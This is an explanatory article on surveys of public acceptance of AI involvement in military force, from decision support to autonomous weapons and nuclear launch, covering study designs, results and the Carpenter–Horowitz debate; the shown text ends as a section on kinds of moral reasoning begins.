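# Public acceptance of AI command over military force

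## What is being delegated, and how is acceptance measured?

Public acceptance of AI command over military force is the willingness of ordinary people to let software take over part of a decision to use weapons. Handing over any such part is called delegation. The part can range from reading a satellite photograph to choosing whom a missile hits or ordering a nuclear launch. Researchers have studied public opinion on delegation mostly through surveys, starting with a US poll in 2013. The subject has since become less hypothetical. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites press reports that AI helped select targets for the 2026 US air strikes on Iran.

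A percentage from one of these surveys means little unless the reader knows how much authority the machine in the question had and which answers the researchers compared.

### The steps of machine authority

Military AI is usually classified more by what the human operator still does than by how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, is based on this principle. Four levels of human involvement cover most cases.

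The lowest level of delegation is decision support, in which AI analyses information or recommends an action while a person decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, software that the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. According to *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026 and in effect made it central to its plans for joint command.

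With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. The Congressional Research Service gives the "fire and forget" missile as an example. An operator picks the target, and the missile then steers itself there. The approval comes before launch, so nobody supervises the last seconds of flight.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out the whole mission, with the operator stepping in only if something goes wrong.

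Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radar emissions and dives onto their source. Its operators cannot call it off after launch.

These steps describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an Altius operator must still make the final decision on each target, which would put the drone in the loop in practice, however it was marketed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in an online journal of law and security, uses this case to argue that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through somebody's choice to let it act alone. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, is harder to classify.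 Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and detonate after losing the radio link. Experts also disagree about what is already in use. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande say the V2U is the closest anyone has come to true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but that no one has fielded it yet.

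Official policy does not draw its limit at any of these steps. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to many news reports, the United States does not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that can differ between weapons and situations. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight". A survey respondent who wants a person to approve every strike is therefore asking for more than the US directive requires.

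### Where targeting, strategic advice and nuclear launch fall

A military can hand over the task of targeting at any of the four steps. Maven helps people find targets, while the Harpy finds targets itself. If a survey asks about "AI in targeting" without specifying the step, respondents will be giving answers about quite different machines.

Strategic advice, in which AI proposes courses of action to a commander, is decision support as long as the commander really chooses among the proposals, but it may not remain so. Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and execute actions in several stages, and Just Security finds no clear place for such systems in the Pentagon's categories. Bondar and Mande propose widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include, as a weapon in its own right, software that selects targets and directs force without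 an operator, even if the drones it commands are simple. Their argument also implies that survey questions about a single drone do not measure acceptance of software that sends out a thousand of them.

Nuclear command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. An AI has a decision-support role if it sorts warning data for an officer, and full autonomy if it gives the launch order. American legislators have treated these roles separately. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill eight days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.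 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Why researchers ask the public

The Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, invokes the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls showing public opposition as evidence that these weapons violate the clause. Lawyers interpret the clause in different ways, but the campaigners' argument gave researchers one reason to find out what the public thinks and how firmly people hold those views.

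Researchers have mostly measured acceptance with ordinary polls. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI in fields from medicine to defence. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments; 29 dealt with security. The review also distinguishes three terms that many researchers use interchangeably: an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable leaning, an opinion is a stated judgement, and acceptance, strictly, is a willingness to use the technology oneself. Few survey respondents will ever operate a weapon like the Harpy, so in research on weapons "acceptance" can hardly mean more than a stated opinion about what the armed forces may do.

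### How a survey experiment works

In a poll, everyone gets the same question. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a question or story (a vignette), randomly assign each participant to read one, and compare the groups' answers. The control group reads the plain version, and treatment groups read versions with an added or altered detail.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a typical survey of 999 American adults between June 7 and 9, 2022. In their vignette, a United Nations force is fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, and intelligence points to a training camp in a village. The commander must choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot decides what to hit, and an autonomous drone, which leaves that decision to a computer program. With either drone, nearby civilians might be mistaken for insurgents and killed.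 The respondents then said which drone the commander should use.

The experiment randomly assigned each respondent to one of five groups. The control group read nothing about error rates. A second group read that, in earlier operations, both drones had been equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Two more groups read that the remote-controlled drone had been more likely to make this mistake, by a modest margin in one group and a larger margin in the other. The last group read the equal-risk version plus a sentence saying that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. Any difference between the answers of the two equal-risk groups would therefore measure the effect of naming someone accountable. Respondents also had to recall the risk figure they had read, a standard check on whether they had taken it in.

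Random assignment lets such a study show cause and effect. With about 200 people in each group, it spreads age, views on war and attitudes toward robots roughly evenly across the groups, along with traits that nobody measured. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would easily produce, the altered detail is the likely reason. Researchers usually call a difference "statistically significant" when a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the detail had no effect.

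In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps these respondents feared that rival states would arm themselves with AI and wanted to keep up, or perhaps they thought AI important, for good and ill. Jungherr and colleagues say that a survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right. An experiment could at least test the first by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents about a rival's programme.

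Experiments have limits too, partly because researchers can vary the story they give respondents but not the respondents' convictions. Rosendorf and colleagues also wanted to know whether people reject autonomous weapons because killing by machine offends human dignity. That objection, if it holds, applies to the autonomous drone in every version of the story, so no version could serve as a comparison. Instead, they measured how much the same respondents cared about dignity a month later and looked for a correlation, which is weaker evidence. Their sample came from Prolific, a website whose participants tend to be younger, more liberal and better educated than Americans at large. Quotas for gender and party corrected some of this. An experiment on such a sample can still show that a detail changes opinion, but the share of its control group that favours a weapon is a poor estimate of national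 support.

Studies can also make comparisons within respondents by having each person judge several cases. Jungherr and colleagues asked every respondent to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

| Authors' label | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
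| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

The advantage is that ratings are compared within each person, so a habitually generous or grudging rater does not distort the comparison. The weakness is that the six uses differ in more than lethality and automation. Jamming a radio and planning an evacuation are different jobs, so a gap between their ratings may not come from the degree of automation. The labels also need careful reading. A system that suggests attack options while a person chooses is still decision support as defined above, and none of the six uses describes a human on the loop. The fully autonomous lethal system is defensive, and the authors expect that an offensive version would draw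 stronger principled objections.

### Reading an odds ratio

Many experiments report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 100 people read a control story and 10 of them choose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Another 100 people read that the drone makes fewer mistakes, and 20 choose it, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.111, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the added detail made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it made people less likely to choose the drone.

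Here the odds ratio is close to the simple ratio, since twice as many people chose the drone. The difference between the two measures grows at higher levels of support. If 60 of the 100 had chosen the drone, the odds would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 13.5, although only six times as many people would have chosen it. Rosendorf and colleagues report an odds ratio of 10.24 between two of their groups, which is a very large shift but not a tenfold rise in the number of supporters.

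### Three meanings of "acceptance threshold"

An acceptance threshold is the point at which support turns into opposition, or the reverse. Researchers look for it in three different places, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

A threshold of authority is the step of delegation at which average support falls below neutral. Locating it in the ratings that Jungherr and colleagues collected requires agreement on the neutral point. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, but they give it as 3.5 in one passage. Whether a country with an average between those two numbers falls below neutral depends on which one is used.

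A performance threshold is the level of accuracy at which people switch from the human to the machine. This is the kind of threshold the drone experiment can detect, but only coarsely. Because the experiment compares a handful of risk levels, it can show at most that the switch happens somewhere between two of them.

Public opinion crosses a threshold of circumstance when something outside the machine, such as a rival's weapons programme, turns minority support into majority support. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when they are more useful militarily than the alternatives. But opposition can weaken without opinion crossing the threshold. A rise in support from 30% to 45%, for example, is large but still leaves supporters in the minority.

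No study has varied the machine's authority, its accuracy and the adversary's conduct together. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary accuracy or the adversary's conduct, and note that testing objections that depend on these conditions would take different questions. Rosendorf and colleagues varied accuracy but kept the same two drones and the same insurgents. Combining all three factors would quickly make an experiment large. Four levels of authority, three error rates and a rival with or without AI would require 24 versions of the story, so a sample of 999 would leave about 40 readers for each.

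## How much machine authority do people accept?

The limit of the authority people will give machines is easiest to find when the same people judge several degrees of delegation. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people to do this, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). The survey ran from January 28 to March 2, 2026, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper dates it to January. Ipsos drew the respondents from its online panel and set quotas to match each country's internet users by age, gender and region.

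### Where support drops

The table shows how appropriate respondents found each of the six uses, on the scale from 1 to 7. Each figure is the simple average of the nine national means in the paper's appendix.

| Authors' label | Non-lethal use | Lethal use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes: 5.27 | Identifying targets for air strikes: 5.05 | 0.22 |
| Human in the loop | Recommending evacuation routes: 5.15 | Suggesting attack options: 4.92 | 0.23 |
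| Autonomous | Drones that disrupt communications: 5.10 | Destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 | 0.59 |

Lethal force lowers the rating by about 0.2 points when a person makes the decision and by about 0.6 when the machine acts alone. When nobody dies, automation has little effect, with the rating falling by only 0.17 points between satellite analysis and AI-controlled jamming drones. The only large drop, about 0.4 points, is between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out. It appears in all nine countries, ranging from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany.

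Respondents found AI that identifies air-strike targets about as appropriate as the jamming drones. This suggests that target-finding software such as Maven is well within what the average respondent accepts. But the question omitted how many targets the AI would propose and how long a person would spend checking each one.

After the last drop, the British average for autonomous lethal force is 3.89, which is on the side of opposition because it falls below the neutral point of 4. The other eight averages are above 4. One passage in the paper incorrectly gives the neutral point as 3.5, but another describes the British average as the only one below the midpoint, which is consistent with 4 and not with 3.5.

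The British average is close to neutral, though. The 767 British responses had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 1.94, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 points. The true average could therefore lie between 3.75 and 4.03, a range that includes neutral.

An average near 4 can also hide wide disagreement. Americans gave the autonomous lethal system an average score of 4.31, which is mildly favourable, but the standard deviation was 1.97. It would have been 2 if every score from 1 to 7 had been equally common.

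The wording probably raised the scores, since the system is defensive and the question does not mention civilians. In a 2015 global online survey cited by Biały and colleagues, 56% of respondents said lethal autonomous weapons should not be developed or used, while 85% said they should not be used for offensive purposes. If people still object more to offensive use, an offensive version of the system might well have scored below 4 in several of the nine countries.

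The averages also leave out everyone who gave no rating. The share choosing "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and 1,097 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses. Those 1,097 were more likely to be older, female and less educated, and they tended to see fewer benefits in AI and object more strongly to lethal autonomy. If they had answered, the averages would probably have been somewhat lower.

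### What predicts a higher rating

Ratings vary much more between individuals than between the six uses, so Jungherr and colleagues also looked at who gives high ratings. They considered three main explanations. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, as a case of machines deciding over life and death, or as one more instrument of military power. The researchers measured each attitude by asking respondents to rate their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each attitude is associated with the ratings when the other attitudes are held constant.

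Each number below is the predicted change in the rating, in points on the seven-point scale, when a respondent scores one point higher on the attitude.

| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal use only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 | 0.07 |
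| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Belief in the benefits of AI is by far the strongest predictor. The model predicts that someone who scores 6 on benefits will rate military AI 1.8 points higher (4 × 0.45) than someone who scores 2 but is alike on the model's other variables. That is more than four times the drop in ratings from AI that suggests attacks to AI that carries them out. Yet none of the benefit statements mentions the armed forces; they are about economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters, and threats to humanity's existence.

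An American poll by CBS News and the polling company YouGov supports the same conclusion. Among the 2,500 adults interviewed between March 16 and 19, 2026, those who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military should not use it for analysis. Analysis is decision support, the mildest form of delegation, so a general dislike of AI seems to affect acceptance even where no machine would make decisions.

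Hawkish respondents, who agree, for example, that war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests, also gave higher ratings. This link was about half as strong for the autonomous lethal system as for the six uses together. Respondents with more confidence in the international order also gave higher ratings. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who doubt international rules would feel a greater need for advanced weapons.

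Principled opposition means agreement with three statements: that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that it is immoral to use lethal ones. It had no detectable effect on the average rating across all six uses, partly because people who object in principle rated the lethal uses slightly lower (−0.06 per point) and the non-lethal ones slightly higher (0.03).

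Principled opposition is clearly linked to lower ratings only for the autonomous lethal system. A person who scores 7 on principled opposition is expected to rate that system about half a point lower than an otherwise similar person who scores 3. Jungherr and colleagues announced their main tests before collecting the data, but not this analysis, so it is exploratory. Still, it fits the drop in the ratings. It also suggests that campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot expect the moral objection to extend automatically to targeting software, which most respondents seem to judge on other grounds.

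### Why worry about AI goes with support

People who worry about AI may favour its military use because they fear falling behind rival states, or because they think AI will have important effects, both good and bad. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that familiarity could explain this pattern, because people who know more about AI may see more of both its promise and its dangers.

The wording of the risk statements is some evidence against fear of rivals as the explanation. The statements concern unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, and none mentions war or foreign states. Fear of rivals would explain the result only if fearing AI led people to fear a rival's AI, which the survey did not measure.

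Mixed feelings are common. In the SPAAI survey (Biały et al., 2025), 41% of respondents saw autonomous weapons as very or fairly beneficial and 71% were concerned about them, so at least 12% held both views. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the statement, which would create a positive correlation between unrelated answers.

Researchers cannot tell from a single survey which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict high scores for both risk and support. A single survey also cannot show which attitude came first. Someone may have decided years ago that the army needs AI and begun to worry about it only after reading what it can do. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure how closely people follow AI and what they expect of rival states, and preferably interview the same people more than once.

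### Familiarity raised support for cars and surgery, but not weapons

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of familiarity with AI, which is different from believing that AI is beneficial. They used two surveys of 1,000 American adults each, conducted before and after the November elections of 2018 and 2020. They asked about self-driving vehicles, surgery by autonomous systems, automated cyber defence, and weapons that "require no input from humans after activation". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5.

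| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Weapons had the least support in both years, and by 2020 all four averages were below the midpoint. The 2020 survey also scored each respondent's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned points for using AI at home, using it at work, letting it choose their music or films, and correctly answering two knowledge questions. Each extra point was associated with 0.09 more support for autonomous vehicles, 0.10 more for surgery and 0.06 more for cyber defence, controlling for age, gender, education and party. For weapons the figure was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

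The separate parts of the score are harder to interpret because the paper's text and appendix report different results. According to the text, people who used AI at home or work were significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons, and knowledge made no difference to support for any of the four technologies. In the appendix, the link with use is not significant, but each correct knowledge answer is associated with a significant drop of 0.14 in support for weapons. The appendix is the better guide because it gives the actual estimates, but the knowledge result rests on two difficult questions. For one, people had to identify which of four statistical techniques was not an example of "supervised learning", which few people outside the field could do except by guessing.

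Horowitz and colleagues argue that Americans know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns but have no experience of them, so everyday contact with AI does not reassure them. This can be only part of the explanation, because hardly anyone has experience of automated cyber defence either, yet support for it rose with familiarity. Weapons may differ simply because they kill people. Respondents worried more about the danger of autonomous weapons to civilians than about any other safety question in the survey.

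This does not necessarily contradict the 2026 finding that a favourable view of AI goes with higher ratings even for an autonomous lethal system, because the American surveys measured use of AI, not opinion of it. Someone who uses AI daily may still think it harmful to society. The American surveys also predate ChatGPT, when using AI could mean little more than accepting a film recommendation from Netflix. Neither study can show whether people who have since grown used to talking to AI have become more willing to let it fight.

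### Why the headline figures disagree

Polls taken within a year of each other found that between 21% and 39% of Americans supported autonomous weapons, while the average American response in the nine-country survey was slightly more favourable than neutral. Much of the difference comes from the form of the question.

Autonomous weapons look least popular when respondents must choose between weapons. In the 2015 global survey that Biały and colleagues cite, 71% would rather see their country wage war with remotely operated weapons than with autonomous ones. In the June 2022 experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. These questions measure preference rather than acceptance, so a respondent who would accept either weapon but slightly prefers a human pilot counts as choosing against the autonomous one. However, a 2024 Japanese study, also in the review by Biały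 and colleagues, found no significant preference for remote control.

A support-or-oppose question offers no rival option. Gallup asked Americans whether they supported the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons; 39% did and 48% did not. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), the poll interviewed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Axios' figures imply that only about 12% of them were strongly in favour. The 39% includes both lukewarm and strong supporters, and developing a weapon is a smaller commitment than using it.

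Support is lower when the question includes deployment. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) describes a poll of 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026. In that poll, 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a summary by ITIF, the think tank that commissioned the poll. The largest group, 49%, took the position ITIF labels "Research, Don't Deploy". The difference between this 21% and the 39% in Gallup's poll ten months earlier doesn't show that support fell, because some people who would have said yes to "development" in the Gallup poll could choose a more cautious answer in this one.

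Of the question formats, the appropriateness scale makes it easiest to express acceptance. Respondents do not have to compare the machine with a human or commit their country to a policy, and they can choose a 5 to show mild acceptance. The result is an average, which cannot be converted into a percentage of supporters without knowing how many people chose each number.

One person could consistently give all these answers. Suppose she thinks a machine may defend a base against attacking forces, and rates that use 5 on the appropriateness scale. She would still choose a drone with a human pilot over one without. She might oppose a national programme to build autonomous weapons, because she expects governments to use them for more than defence, yet want scientists to study them. She would count as an opponent on the forced choice and the support-or-oppose question, fall in the middle on the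 deployment question, and count as accepting the machine on the appropriateness scale.

Polls also differ in date, sample and weapon, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. Answers from the same people in the same survey are better evidence. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, Americans supported using autonomous weapons for a mission of high importance to national security (average 2.31) more than developing them (2.03). The pattern was reversed for autonomous surgery, which respondents were more willing to see developed than to undergo themselves.

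Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Topline Report* (2026) contains three more versions of the question, from the advocacy group's poll of about 2,200 people on March 6–8, 2026. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. A rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force had 73% support, and 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". Rocco's announcement of the results for the group, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, cited the 75% figure. At least 4% of respondents must have both wanted human judgment and accepted weapons that decide alone, since 75% and 29% add up to 104%.

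The sharpest contrast is within the nine-country survey. Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control averaged 6.0 out of 7, yet respondents still gave a rating of 4.51 to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Some respondents may have pictured the enemy units as empty vehicles or incoming drones. Others may have felt that an officer who switches the system on is in control of it. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially when the statement is a moral principle and agreeing has no consequences for them.

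## Do wording and moral conviction change the answer?

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and critics soon accused it of scaring the public with its name. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that accusation with a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults from May 10 to 12, reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013). The poll asked how people felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war, and then whether they supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life.

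| Answer | Autonomous weapons in war | Campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

In total, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign.

### The name "killer robots" made no measurable difference

In the first question, a random half of the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter reported on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva that the groups' answers barely differed, and that no difference was outside the margin of error.

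The words "killer robots" appeared only in the campaign's name, so the result strictly concerns support for a ban. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add that "killer" is easy to overlook in the longer phrase. Both groups had also just read that the weapons choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop", so the name may have added little.

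The test could also have missed a small effect. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, but about 7 points for a difference between two halves of it. Even if the neutral wording had lowered opposition by 7 points, about half of the people given that wording would still have opposed the weapons, so the name cannot account for most of the opposition.

Films might have frightened people long before the poll, so respondents were asked which blockbusters they had seen. A random half got this question before the one about weapons. In *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article on the political science website Good Authority, Carpenter reported that neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being reminded of such films significantly changed opinion. But Young and Carpenter later analyzed apparently the same survey and found, as they explain on Good Authority, that people who had seen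 a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film question came first.

The questions were asked in random order, so the reminder itself probably hardened these fans' opposition. Fans may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to films, since their viewing habits were not randomly assigned. The effect was limited to the most devoted viewers, who are too few to explain why a majority of the sample objected.

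### Words for the people under attack

In a survey question, the description of the people a weapon may kill could matter more than the name used for the weapon. Utych (2021) tested this for war in general in *Human or not?*. In March 2014, 288 American undergraduates rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 4.59 for the statement that the United States should do whatever it takes to capture al-Qaeda leaders, and 3.62 when the words "even if this leads to the death of civilians" were added.

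That addition gives people new information as well as different wording. In a test that changed only the wording, students read that the United States should do everything possible to minimise either "the killing of foreign civilians" or "the elimination of non-combatant targets". Agreement averaged 5.95 for the plain version and 5.54 for the euphemism, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level once Utych controlled for politics. The euphemism "collateral damage" had no effect.

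In a second experiment, in summer 2014, white Americans read a text that described terrorists in either ordinary or dehumanising language. Those who read the dehumanising version became more hawkish. However, Utych dropped 483 of the 1,106 participants because they had skimmed the text or did not believe it, and the effects shrink when he includes them.

Neither experiment involved a machine making decisions. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes an experiment that varies whether an operator or a machine decides on a US drone strike, and how words or pictures present the target. Lushenko and his co-authors ran it among Americans and planned to repeat it in Israel, but the November 2025 article gives only their expectations, not results. In their earlier studies, a target's skin colour and location did not raise support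 for US drone strikes, and support was highest when respondents learned none of these details. If that also holds for autonomous weapons, the unspecified "enemy units" in the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues may have made the lethal system easier to accept.

### What respondents wrote in their own words

Carpenter also invited respondents to explain their answers. She reported her preliminary coding of about half the comments in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* The most common objection was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. An active-duty respondent wrote that "humans are the moral check on military actions", and a veteran feared that a machine would not notice that supposed enemy fighters were children.

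Further comments on Good Authority express both principled objections and revulsion. One opponent wrote that "killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack", and another wrote that "it's creepy and inhumane". Some had practical worries, such as hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant who might turn the weapons on Americans. Very few mentioned a robot uprising.

Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. They seldom mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody in the survey thought machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, an argument some experts make for the weapons.

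Troops were apparently less enthusiastic. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the University of Massachusetts's announcement of the results, reports opposition among 73% of active-duty personnel and 63% of veterans. The first figure is unreliable because active-duty personnel make up less than 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 can include only a few of them.

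Many of the undecided also leaned toward caution. On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter quotes one who wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." She infers that the 55% may understate opposition. That is plausible, though a vague worry in a comment is weaker evidence than a chosen answer, and this respondent could have chosen "somewhat oppose".

After picking an answer, people may write down a respectable justification rather than the reasons that formed their opinion. But in a 2012 online study that Millar and Moon describe, participants changed their kind of reasoning as well as their answer. Many supported arming remote-controlled Predator drones for practical reasons, such as the safety of soldiers. When asked about autonomous Predators, the same people objected on principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The questionnaire may have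 caused part of this shift, since only the introduction to the remote-controlled drones mentioned the safety of pilots, and everyone answered the questions in the same order.

### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz thought Carpenter's question told respondents too little about the weapons. Someone who dislikes all weapons would oppose autonomous ones too, and someone who knows nothing about autonomous weapons might picture the Terminator. In 2015 he ran two survey experiments, published in 2016, to see whether opposition would persist once people knew what the weapons were for.

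The first experiment had five groups. The baseline group read that autonomous weapons choose targets and fire without a human in the loop, and said whether they approved of the United States developing them. The other four groups read the same description with a purpose and a level of performance added:

- protecting US personnel, more effective than other options
- protecting US personnel, not more effective
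- attacking, more effective than other options
- attacking, not more effective

The two "protect" versions referred to defending naval ships and military bases against foreign militaries and militant groups.

In the baseline group, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Horowitz reports that support was significantly higher when the question said either that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives. His exchange with Carpenter does not include percentages for those conditions.

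Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva, puts opposition at 50% among respondents who read that the weapons were necessary and effective. Horowitz did not dispute the figure in his reply. If it is right, the favourable description did not reduce opposition, which was 48% without it. The new supporters would have come, on balance, from the undecided. That would fit Horowitz's view that many people have no settled opinion about these weapons, but it would also mean that the framing converted hardly any convinced opponents.

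A rival's weapons programme may also weaken opposition. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a lecture report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz said moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. The think tank Brookings found a smaller shift in 2018. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so, while 25% still said no.

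### Did the experiment measure conscience?

Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, so it was too early to say that they violate the Martens Clause's "public conscience". Carpenter objected that he had loaded the questions. His conditions invited people to imagine advantages, and none mentioned what her own respondents had feared, such as dead civilians or malfunctions. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had described weapons turning on their masters.

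Horowitz answered that some respondents had read that the weapons were *not* more effective than others. But Carpenter is right, because being no more effective is not a drawback. Horowitz reasonably left out drawbacks because Carpenter's poll had already found opposition, and he wanted to know whether it would weaken. His experiment therefore shows that favorable information about the weapons raises support, but not how much unfavorable information would lower it.

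Carpenter's deeper objection was that conscience concerns what people think is right, but Horowitz had asked about military advantage. She compared his conditions to survey questions in which torture would stop a ticking bomb. Such questions lead some Americans to accept torture, but a majority still opposed it throughout the Bush administration. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that weighing costs and benefits can be part of a moral judgement, unless the clause is about acts that are wrong whatever they achieve.

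He has a point, since someone who approves of a weapon because it saves soldiers' lives may be following their conscience. But approval of a weapons programme doesn't show whether that was their reason. Carpenter's 55% doesn't show this either, because she asked how people felt about the weapons, not whether using them was right. Her evidence about conscience comes from the written comments.

The two also disagreed about whether a neutral question is possible. Carpenter argued that researchers should ask people what they think without prompting them, and then let them explain. Horowitz replied that the public knows little about foreign policy and forms its views partly from how politicians and campaigners present an issue, so opinion always depends on context. Carpenter's own wording supports Horowitz's view. Her first question mentions that "several nations are developing robotic weapons",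 which hints at rivals and may have raised support. Her second describes the campaigners as "non-profit citizen groups" and leaves out the arguments against a treaty.

Millar and Moon identify a different weakness in the experiment. They imagine a poll asking whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they want protection from terrorists. Support in Horowitz's "protect" conditions may similarly have reflected, in part, a wish to protect sailors, which would raise support for almost any weapon. To separate that wish from support for autonomous weapons, researchers would have to describe the same mission to other groups with a remotely piloted weapon and see whether support rose as much.

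Carpenter's poll is the better guide to what Americans thought in 2013 before anyone had tried to persuade them, while Horowitz's experiment better indicates what could happen if a government argued for the weapons without opposition. A real debate would include opposing arguments, and Horowitz himself suggested testing moral, humanitarian and military arguments on both sides.

### Four kinds of reasoning

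Some opponents seem easier to persuade than others. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of an attitude depends both on whether it rests on moral conviction and on whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of its use. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of reasoning.

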